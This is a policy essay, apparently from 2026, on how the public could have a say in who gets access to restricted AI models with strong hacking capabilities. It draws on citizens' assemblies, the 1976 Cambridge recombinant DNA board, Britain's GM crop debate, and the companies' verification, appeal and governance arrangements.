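Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin leads, used the method for Meta's Community Forum on chatbots in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes an online weekend in which small groups discussed policy proposals, each presented with arguments for and against. Software ran the discussions, queuing speakers and prompting quiet participants to speak. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with differing views.

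The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of these and kept the rest as a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 attended, about 9% of everyone interviewed. YouGov recruited from opt-in panels, so this was not strictly the random sample that the method calls for.

Some of the figures Chang and colleagues report cast doubt on their description of the participants as highly representative. About 65% of the Germans had the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate for university entrance, compared with just over a third of German adults. About 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while Pew Research Center found a few months later that only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education,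 which helps correct for the high share of well-educated Germans but does less to correct for the high share of chatbot users.

After the weekend, more people in every country thought AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. The share who had used a chatbot also rose, by 12 points among the Americans, so some of the new optimism may have come from trying chatbots rather than from the discussion.

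### Cambridge, 1976

The closest precedent for asking lay people about a risky technology comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, though it involved neither a lottery nor a survey. In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory there for research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most US biomedical research, was about to publish safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained their experiments, and Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory.

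A local newspaper put the plan on its cover on 8 June with the words "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked the university so much that he had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. He called a public hearing two weeks later. In the recording preserved in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

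Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that in July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked for a citizens' board to examine the danger.

The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the members himself. Some people had urged him to combine supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a panel of scientists, but Sullivan (1976) told the council that scientists were the ones arguing, so it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He instead approached residents "from different walks of life", and nine agreed to serve.

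The members included a hospital nun, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a university policy scholar and two former city councillors. The group was varied but not a cross-section of Cambridge. The chairman, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, became chairman of the remaining eight.

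The board had to consider only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees, take questions from residents, and hire consultants if Sullivan approved. Over about four months it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses included NIH officials, eminent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians, and left-wing critics. Fifty years later, Cambridge Day compared the board to a jury that heard both sides.

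In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, under the NIH guidelines and some stricter rules of its own. P3 laboratories would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survived outside a laboratory, monitor workers for escaped organisms, and put an outsider on their safety committees.

George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson's only reservation was that the rule on weakened bacteria seemed strict enough for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that officials might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution was not much trouble. The rule came from a University of Michigan study, so the board members were choosing between experts' proposals rather than doing the science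 themselves.

They also wrote in their report that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Agreement among the board's eight appointees would not have met that condition, and the board had no power to authorise anything.

The Cambridge city council adopted the board's rules 9–0 in its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Vellucci had proposed a complete ban on 7 February and lost. He then voted for the rules but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The ordinance banned any experiment that needed stricter containment than a P3 laboratory and weakened bacteria. It also set up a permanent committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200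 a day and possible closure.

That committee was inspecting Harvard's new laboratory in 1978 while the NIH was already planning to relax its own guidelines (The Harvard Crimson, 1978). In 1980 the council revived the original board to consider companies that wanted to manufacture products with the technique (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The committee still exists, and about 130 biotech companies now hold permits in the city. According to Cambridge Day, recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis in Cambridge or anywhere else. That fits the board's decision to allow the research, but it also means nobody can tell whether the extra precautions helped.

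The board had some advantages that would be hard to reproduce for a frontier model. The risky experiments had stopped while it worked, so its answer could change what happened next. Experts on both sides were willing to testify, and hardly any of the evidence was secret. Park and Thacher, who wanted more popular control over science, admired the result but warned that Sullivan's method depends on having an official who chooses fairly. A lottery would remove that dependence, but it would not stop research from moving elsewhere. On the night of the vote, councillor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, they would do it in basements in Belmont, the next town.

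### Six weeks for the whole of Britain

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? and pledged to consider lay people's views along with those of its experts (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

Anyone could join in. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) estimate that there were more than 600 local meetings and some 20,000 participants, and count 36,553 completed questionnaires, all within six weeks.

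Britain's public debate on GM crops was open to anyone, and it mostly attracted people who already had strong views. Just over half of those who took part wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, according to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Shortly afterwards, interviewers put the debate's questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people. In that sample, 36% were against GM food, 13% were in favour and 39% were neither, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared the two sets of answers in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* and concluded that the open responses had missed much of the public's ambivalence.

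The organisers had foreseen the problem of self-selection and recruited 77 people with no previous involvement in the subject, who met twice in small groups, with two weeks in between to read and keep a diary. They didn't want early commercial growing of GM crops either, but they favoured delay over a permanent ban. As they learned more, they became more convinced of some medical benefits and more worried about the risks. Self-selection therefore seems to have exaggerated outright opposition to GM crops, but not the wish to wait.

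A committee of MPs called the GM debate "an opportunity missed". According to the summary of TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), they blamed the government for allowing too little money and far too little time. The official reviews of the science and economics came out too late to inform the debate. Rowe and colleagues found that it had little influence on later policy. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize in principle, though its developer soon dropped it.

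For a decision about AI access, a clear link between the public's input and the decision would matter much more than a large number of participants. The Cambridge panel had only eight members, but they had a single question to consider and the council was waiting for their answer. Thousands of people took part in the British debate, but nobody had settled how ministers would use what they said.

### What AI exercises have asked

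Organisers have run many deliberations on AI since 2023, but most were about how AI should behave. The 38 proposals in Meta's 2023 forum covered, for example, whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a bot and whether it should respond to emotional cues. The nearest topic to access was whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots.

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford brought together about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The participants liked the idea of agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users could control this, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

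It is harder to establish what Meta changed as a result. In Meta's announcement of the 2023 results, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) hoped that other companies, researchers and governments would also benefit from them. After feedback, Meta promised to publish more about how it was acting on the results, and the Stanford lab arranged calls to update past participants. This resembles the duty to reply to an assembly, except that Meta took it on voluntarily and is reporting on its own performance.

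Another forum followed in November 2025 with 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the main questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in the forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* does not name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models the 2026 restrictions covered.

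The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, ran what it called alignment assemblies in 2023. In one, held with OpenAI, about 1,000 Americans said which risks from AI they most wanted addressed. Despite the name, these exercises were closer to interactive surveys than to citizens' assemblies, because participants didn't spend weekends together questioning witnesses. CIP now runs Global Dialogues, in which people from many countries answer questions online. In one result, 58% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. CIP's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and US AI safety institutes among the users of these findings, but that use could range from changing a test to reading a summary.

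Governments and universities have come closer to the standard design. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium brought together 60 residents chosen by lottery to discuss the future of AI in Europe over three weekends. The panel produced a joint set of messages to policymakers rather than a before-and-after survey. The EU had already agreed on the substance of its AI Act, so the panel could influence only what came later.

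In March 2024, Taiwan's government held a deliberative poll on using AI to protect the reliability of online information. It invited people by text message, and about 450 took part. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credits the poll with helping to produce a law against online fraud passed that summer. But Tang organised the poll, and politicians already had good reason to act against scams, so it is unclear how much the poll contributed. Still, it is the clearest case of a public deliberation on AI having some effect on a law.

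Stanford ran a deliberative poll in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the poll covered Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about people, not generative AI. A month later, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in an assembly on AI in general and agreed on 20 proposals, which appear in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

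None of these exercises appears to have asked who should be allowed to use a frontier model. Most took place before April 2026, when vetted access first became news. A stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh brought together 99 people in spring 2026, but they weren't chosen by lottery. Its report called for a citizens' assembly on AI (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

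### Who should get a hacking model first?

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that one has to look closely at where citizens' assemblies are particularly well suited. They are badly suited to choosing organisations one at a time, but their members can help write the criteria that somebody else applies. Anthropic's list had more than 200 places by early June, and a retired bus driver can't judge whether a particular water company protects its passwords.

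Suppose Congress asked an assembly, "When a new AI model is too good at hacking for general release, which organisations should be able to use it first, and on what conditions?" Its members would have to rely on experts for technical information. The table pairs each technical finding with a value judgement the members would still have to make even if every expert agreed.

| What experts would need to establish | What the assembly could then decide |
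|---|---|
| How many serious flaws the model can find in the software of hospitals, banks and power companies | Whether hospitals should come before banks |
| How often attackers steal accounts from small organisations compared with large ones | How much extra risk is worth taking to include small organisations |
| How soon open-weights models are likely to match the restricted model | When the restriction should end if nobody renews it |
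| Whether checks on foreign applicants are as reliable as checks on American ones | Whether a hospital in Leeds should wait behind one in Ohio |

The two columns can't be separated completely. An assessor who calls an applicant "secure enough" has already decided how much risk is acceptable. It would be better for the assessor to estimate, for example, that attackers would steal one in 200 such accounts each year, and let the members decide whether to accept that risk.

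Where experts disagree, members could make a conditional recommendation, such as admitting small hospitals unless testers find that more than a certain share of accounts are at risk. They might also make recommendations that don't require an opinion about how good the model is at hacking, such as giving every rejected applicant a written reason or reserving a fixed share of places for organisations without a lobbyist.

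The organisers would have to decide who could enter the lottery. If they sent invitations to random addresses in the United States, they could include the foreign nationals who live there, which an election can't. People abroad would still be excluded. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) considered a global assembly as one of five ways to involve the public in AI. A less ambitious option would be to call foreign users as witnesses, so that the members at least heard how a sudden loss of access would affect those users.

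### Can lay people do it, and would anyone listen?

A security engineer might reasonably object that people who had never heard of Claude in June can't learn enough in four weekends. The Cambridge board is evidence that a small group can understand a technical dispute well enough to satisfy scientists on both sides. But it is only one case, and the board included a doctor and a public health nurse, spent about 100 hours on testimony and deliberation, and considered a very narrow question. An assembly of 100 people meeting for four weekends would have perhaps 50 hours. It could probably work out criteria for access, but not judge whether a particular jailbreak was serious, and some of the evidence needed for that judgment may also be classified.

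Members may still follow the experts too closely, particularly if the same few people write the briefing and answer the questions. Many of the best-informed experts on frontier models work for the developers, and a company that wants to keep control of its list could present its own criteria as the only practical ones. Cambridge avoided a similar problem with Harvard because scientists nearby disagreed with the university and were willing to say so. Organisers of an AI assembly could let rival companies, independent researchers and rejected applicants each choose some of the witnesses. Sullivan's reason for keeping partisans off his board doesn't apply to partisans who only testify.

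The body that sets the question has even more control than the one that chooses the witnesses. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum and sponsored a discussion of how chatbots should behave, a legitimate subject that posed little threat to its business. A government could likewise ask citizens how to explain an access restriction when they would rather discuss whether to have one. GM Nation? partly addressed this problem by holding early workshops in which ordinary people said what mattered to them about GM crops. Members can also ignore the limits they are given, at some risk of annoying the sponsor. The Cambridge board was asked only about local safety, but it also urged the federal government to regulate industry and keep a national register of laboratory workers.

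Assemblies cost a lot per member. France spent more than €5 million on its 150-member climate convention of 2019–20. Britain spent about £500,000 on GM Nation?, which critics thought was too little. Both sums are small for AI policy, where one industry-backed political fund started with more than $100 million for the midterms. Still, the expense would be hard to justify for a restriction as short as the 13-day limit on Gemini 4 Argon, which would have ended before organizers had sent the invitations. An assembly makes more sense for rules that apply to successive models.

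The evidence on whether governments act on citizens' proposals is much more discouraging. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without a filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021, the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. In British Columbia, an assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004 and the government put it to a referendum, as it had promised. Nearly 58% voted for it, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

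Ireland went further. In 2017 its assembly recommended removing the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and voters approved the change in 2018 by 66% to 34%. The assembly's 99 members helped produce a proposal that politicians had avoided for years, but the whole electorate made the final decision.

That final vote also answers an objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people who had no part in an assembly have no good reason to accept its conclusions blindly. Even if its members resemble the public on the first day, they may not think like the public by the last, because they have learned things the public hasn't. Better deliberation may widen this gap. A member who changed her mind about Mythos after four weekends of evidence can't consent on behalf of a neighbour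 who heard none of it.

The United States has no procedure for holding a national referendum on access to hacking models. Congress could instead promise in advance to hold a recorded vote on the assembly's criteria within, say, 90 days. If Congress passed the criteria, they would have the authorisation that the 2026 lists lacked, and voters who disliked the result would know which representatives to blame.

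## How can a company be made to answer for whom it admits?

An assembly could write criteria for access, but somebody would still have to apply them to each organisation that wanted a model. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI do most of this selection themselves. Both now take applications through a form, which is fairer than the arrangement in spring, when organisations had to lobby Anthropic for a place. To judge how well a company chooses, an outsider would need to know its criteria, whom it has admitted, what it charges, why it refuses applicants and what they can do next.

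### What the companies publish

On 6 October, Anthropic extended its verification scheme for security work to its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access lets organisations use the models to write attack code and break into systems with permission. Specialized Access covers tests of power grids, flight systems and payment networks between banks.

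The criteria are quite specific. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, but the firm can find out what it lacks before it applies.

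In August, OpenAI announced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. On its help page, the company says it considers identity checks, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A water company can't tell from this how it would compare with a bank. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic is now more generous to individuals, since an independent researcher with a paid account can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

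| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Evidence listed for each tier | General factors, with detailed security rules for individuals |
| Members | 11 launch partners named in April, most later members not | Some partners named |
| Price | Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written | Subsidised credits for some applicants; paying doesn't guarantee access |
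| Reasons for refusal | General grounds listed in October, missing by December | Support staff can't explain the identity checks |
| After a refusal | Apply again after seven days | Try again if the system allows it; support staff can't override the result |

A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a hospital would pay $120 to have Mythos 5.2 read 10 million tokens of code and write a million tokens of findings. The same job would have cost $375 at the price Anthropic set in April for Mythos Preview. Real bills could be much higher, because a model may read the same code many times, but the model's price is unlikely to be what keeps most hospitals out.

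Finding out who was admitted is much harder. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and describes more than 40 others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more joined in June. The public learned from the Financial Times that the newcomers included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*.

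Anthropic moved all existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access in October. These members did not need new approval for current models, whereas new applicants for that tier face an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the US government. Organisations admitted before Anthropic published criteria therefore kept the highest level of access. Anthropic may have checked them just as carefully in spring, but outsiders cannot compare the two reviews.

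A good argument for keeping the full list private is that hackers could use it to choose whose accounts to steal. But Anthropic could publish figures that wouldn't identify individual members such as hospitals: how many members it has in each country and industry, how many are small, and what share of applicants it turns down.

### When the company says no

In October, Anthropic listed five kinds of reason for refusing an organisation. One was the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Another was its customers, since Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, spy agencies or the police. By 2 December, the list was no longer on the page. If the same reasons still apply, a rejected applicant now has less information for working out why it was refused.

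OpenAI can reject applicants for access without explaining why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on the company's forum, a security researcher reported passing the identity check by an outside firm, Persona, but still failing OpenAI's application. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly, and OpenAI had approved a colleague from the same team. An OpenAI employee replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals". By late November, some applicants could try again, but OpenAI said that its support staff could not override a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

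OpenAI has also admitted removing some individuals' Blue access because of a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of success. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user who had had approved access for more than a month described reapplying and being told that the new refusal was a "definitive eligibility result". This is one person's account, though it fits OpenAI's description of the problem. The original approval may have been the error, but if so, nobody seems to have told the user.

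A company has a reason to keep the details of its identity checks secret, since fraudsters could use them to pass. It could still have a second employee review an applicant's file and correct any mistake without revealing those details. Anthropic already does something similar for blocked requests. It told an approved user in a September email that its staff would review a particular block if the user sent in a form (Anthropic, 2026). Applicants whom Anthropic keeps out of the programme altogether have more to complain about, but they can only apply again. That helps a firm that has found better evidence, but not one whose good evidence was misjudged by a careless reviewer the first time.

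European law may give individuals a little more recourse. The EU's data-protection rules restrict fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and often entitle that person to human review. If a company automatically rejected a researcher in Berlin, she could try to use this right, though a court might not consider being denied a hacking tool serious enough. A rejected hospital couldn't use it, because the rules protect only individuals.

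### What the companies have asked the public

Both companies have consulted the public several times, mostly about how their models should behave.

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One suggested topic was when a chatbot should criticise public figures. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic inputs to AI* that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only model behaviour, although OpenAI accepted that other subjects, such as guidelines on use, could benefit from democratic oversight.

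The teams' results were mostly about method. Rappler reports that 85% of one team's participants supported a clause saying that whatever policy they chose should be updated regularly, which few people would probably oppose. More usefully, the team found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. OpenAI said it would design systems to use public input, but the grants didn't bind it to any result.

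Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. Researchers turned the popular ones into a "public constitution", trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the two sets of principles overlapped by about 50%. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias on nine social measures and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

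Abiri complains that Anthropic then ignored this evidence, since its 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. He also describes the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, which is arithmetically correct but could mislead, because a principle that appears in only one document doesn't necessarily conflict with the other. The experiment did have a small effect on a product. In 2024, Anthropic itself chose one principle from the public's version, about respecting disability rights, and added it to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

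OpenAI's later work led to more changes. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. They largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't, though the company decided which disagreements to act on. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of both how people use AI and how AI behaves, but OpenAI has so far used them only for AI behaviour.

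The largest exercise, Anthropic's *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026), surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whom YouGov recruited from its online panel in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts. Legal liability for AI companies was among the top three ways to make sure AI serves humanity for 47% of people, and independent watchdogs with real power were for 29%.

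Anthropic reported no results on who should get a model. The closest question asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI (56% of the sample) expected significant disruption, as did about a third of everyone else, which together makes roughly a quarter of Americans. The figure is from before Mythos and concerns losing all AI, so it probably overstates how many would have missed one model. But it suggests that access already mattered to tens of millions of people, and Anthropic could easily add a question about access to the next survey.

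Anthropic published the survey results on 12 June, by coincidence the day the government stopped it from supplying Fable 5 to foreigners. It mentioned a recent policy proposal that it considered relevant, which included government power to block or recall dangerous models, but it didn't claim that the survey had changed a product.

### Consultation without a concession

Critics of such exercises say that they let a company look democratic without giving anything up. In VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*, a member of OpenAI's staff answered that the grants were partly a way for the company to see its own blind spots. That is a good reason to ask people questions, but a company can do so without giving the public any power over its decisions.

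The companies' better argument is that they, rather than the people who answer a survey, are responsible for what happens if a criminal gets Mythos. A company that promised to follow a vote on access might have to give a dangerous tool to an applicant it had good reason to distrust. Anthropic can also point out that it publishes results that embarrass it, such as the 15%, and that it has asked for a law under which officials could overrule it. A company that only wanted to protect its own power would be unlikely to ask for such a law unless it expected the law to hurt its rivals more.

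This answer works well for individual applicants but less well for general rules, such as whether rejected applicants should get a written reason. None of the public input exercises included even that question. The record also contains no example of a company doing something it clearly disliked because the public asked for it.

In 2009, Facebook went further and promised to let users vote on changes to its policies, and to accept the result if more than 30% of active users took part. In November 2012, it proposed abolishing the votes, and users voted on the proposal that December. About 88% of those who voted wanted to keep the votes, but only around 670,000 people took part, far below the threshold of roughly 300 million, and Facebook abolished the votes. With turnout that low, the company could reasonably say that most users didn't care, but it had also chosen the threshold itself, and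 no vote ever came near it.

A company could make a smaller promise. Before asking people about access, it could say which decisions their answers might change and promise a public reply by a set date, as the sponsor of a well-designed assembly does. The company would still have the final say, but people could check whether it had kept its promise.

### Who can overrule the company?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have bodies that are supposed to protect the public interest from ordinary commercial pressure.

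Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first five in 2023, and trustees elect their successors. The trustees can influence access by choosing directors who care about it, but choosing customers isn't part of their job. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic set up the trust to serve a purpose rather than named people, so a clinic denied access to a model probably couldn't sue the trustees for neglecting its interests.

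The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power. Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, this non-profit has been able to appoint and remove all the directors of the company that sells ChatGPT, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise it and negotiated the terms of the reorganisation. Voters elect both of them, so a Californian who thinks OpenAI is neglecting its public mission can complain to an elected official. But that official's job is to enforce the foundation's legal duties, which a disappointing answer from Daybreak is unlikely to breach.

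OpenAI's history also shows that a right to dismiss people can be hard to use. In November 2023, the non-profit's board fired Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back and replace most of the board. A board that tried to overrule managers about access might face less resistance, because fewer jobs and less money would depend on the decision. But directors will remember what happened to OpenAI's board, and that may make them reluctant to try.

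Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals, so it is a closer model for people whom a company has refused access. Facebook and Instagram users can ask it to review a decision to remove or keep a post. Meta picked the first co-chairs, chose the other early members with them, and pays for the board through a trust. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may reject but must answer within 60 days.

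In its best-known case, the board ruled in May 2021 that Facebook was right to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but wrong to make the suspension indefinite, because its rules did not allow that. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years and published rules for similar cases. If Anthropic or OpenAI refused an applicant without a clear reason, the applicant might want a similar ruling.

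But the board can handle very few cases. By the end of 2021, users had sent it more than a million appeals, and it had published about 20 decisions. Meta can also change the rules the board works under. In January 2025, it ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised Meta for acting hastily.

An appeals board for access would probably get far fewer cases, because most people don't need a hacking tool. Universities, hospitals and consumer groups could nominate its five members, and the AI companies could fund it jointly. A rejected applicant could ask the board to check whether the company had followed its own criteria. The board could read the confidential file, order a fresh review by different staff, and publish a short summary without the applicant's name. It couldn't do much about Specialized Access, where the US government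 helps review applicants, or about an order like the June directive, which a company has to obey even if the appeals board disagrees.

Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body combining private and public organisations might eventually be the best place for large security projects such as Glasswing. It didn't say whether that body would choose the projects' members.

In September, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord also requires its signatories to hire outside auditors by the end of December. These evaluators and auditors may learn a lot about whether a model is safe, but that doesn't settle who should have it. A company can also hire a lenient auditor. US law addresses this problem for the accounts of listed companies by requiring audit firms to register with an oversight board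 that inspects their work. The accord has no such arrangement.

Auditors could still review access decisions if their contracts covered them. For instance, a company could give them 100 accepted applications and 100 rejected ones, with the names removed, and ask whether it had treated similar organisations alike. If small hospitals were rejected much more often than large ones with the same security, the auditors could say so publicly.

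### Half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving half the stock of AI companies into a publicly owned fund, and most people in Verasight's June survey supported the proposal. How much say this would give the public over access to the companies' models depends on the shares' voting rights and who casts the votes.

Shareholders normally influence a company's choice of customers only indirectly, by electing directors, who appoint the managers who run schemes such as Daybreak. A fund with half the votes would win most elections for directors, since it could lose only if nearly every other shareholder opposed it. It could back candidates who promised to publish the criteria for access or set up an appeals board.

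Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI works quite like this. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so a fund with half the shares might elect none of them unless the law also changed the foundation's rights. At Anthropic, the fund would have no vote on the directors the trust elects. But it could probably stop other shareholders from weakening the trust, because they would need a large majority, which they couldn't reach without the fund.

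The fund could also sue the companies' directors for neglecting the public interest, which ordinary people can't do. Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects against profit. Generally, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if the company is listed, can sue directors for failing to do this. A fund with half the stock would easily qualify, unlike a clinic that can't get Mythos. But courts give directors a lot of freedom in how they balance these interests.

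Somebody would have to vote on the public's behalf. Alaska's residents receive a yearly payment from a state fund built on oil money, but the governor appoints the trustees who run it, and residents don't vote on how it invests. If the president appointed the trustees of an AI fund, the administration that ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June would also have had half the votes at Anthropic. Congress could instead let citizens elect the trustees, or choose some of them by lottery, and require them to consult the public before voting on anything that affects access.

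Owning half the company would also give the public a reason to want more sales. If a wider release of Mythos raised the yearly payment, the trustees might favour it for the money, just as private investors might. And the fund would belong to Americans, so a hospital in Leeds would still have no vote.

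## Can the public have a say when the evidence is secret and time is short?

Comment periods, assemblies and shareholder votes take weeks or months, and they work best when people can see the evidence. An official who restricts a model in an emergency may have only a few hours and be unable to tell anyone what prompted the decision.

### The case for deciding without the public

Publishing a weakness can help attackers until somebody fixes it. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. He told a small group of software makers, who worked in secret for months and released their fixes together in July. Other people worked out the flaw's details within two weeks of the release. If Kaminsky had asked the public in March whether to keep the flaw secret, attackers would have learned where to look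 months before the fixes were released.

AI companies now face the same problem. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods. They expect to move their own systems to safer encryption by mid-2027, so publishing now could give attackers months to build on the work.

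Misuse can also happen much faster than consultation. A criminal with access to a strong hacking model could break into a hospital's network on the first day of a 30-day comment period. For open weights, the delay could make the decision pointless, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Developers also lose control if somebody steals the weights.

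Finally, officials may know things they can't share. Suppose a spy agency intercepts a message in which a gang says it has used a public model to help it attack water companies. If the government announced this, the gang would change phones and the agency would lose its best source. The agency might hesitate to tell even the model's developer, because the developer employs thousands of people and the news could leak.

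Together, these are good reasons to let somebody act first and explain later, but weaker reasons to keep the rules secret or never explain.

### What secrecy can hide

In 1953, the US Supreme Court did not read an accident report before letting the Air Force withhold it as a military secret. The report was about a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing equipment. The widows of three civilians on board had sued, and the Air Force argued that releasing the report would endanger national security. The daughter of one victim found the declassified report in 2000. It described a badly maintained plane and contained almost nothing about the equipment. An appeal court later refused to reopen the case, partly because the Air Force might honestly have thought in the 1950s that any detail was sensitive. If the Supreme Court judges had read the report, they could have decided for themselves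 whether its details were sensitive.

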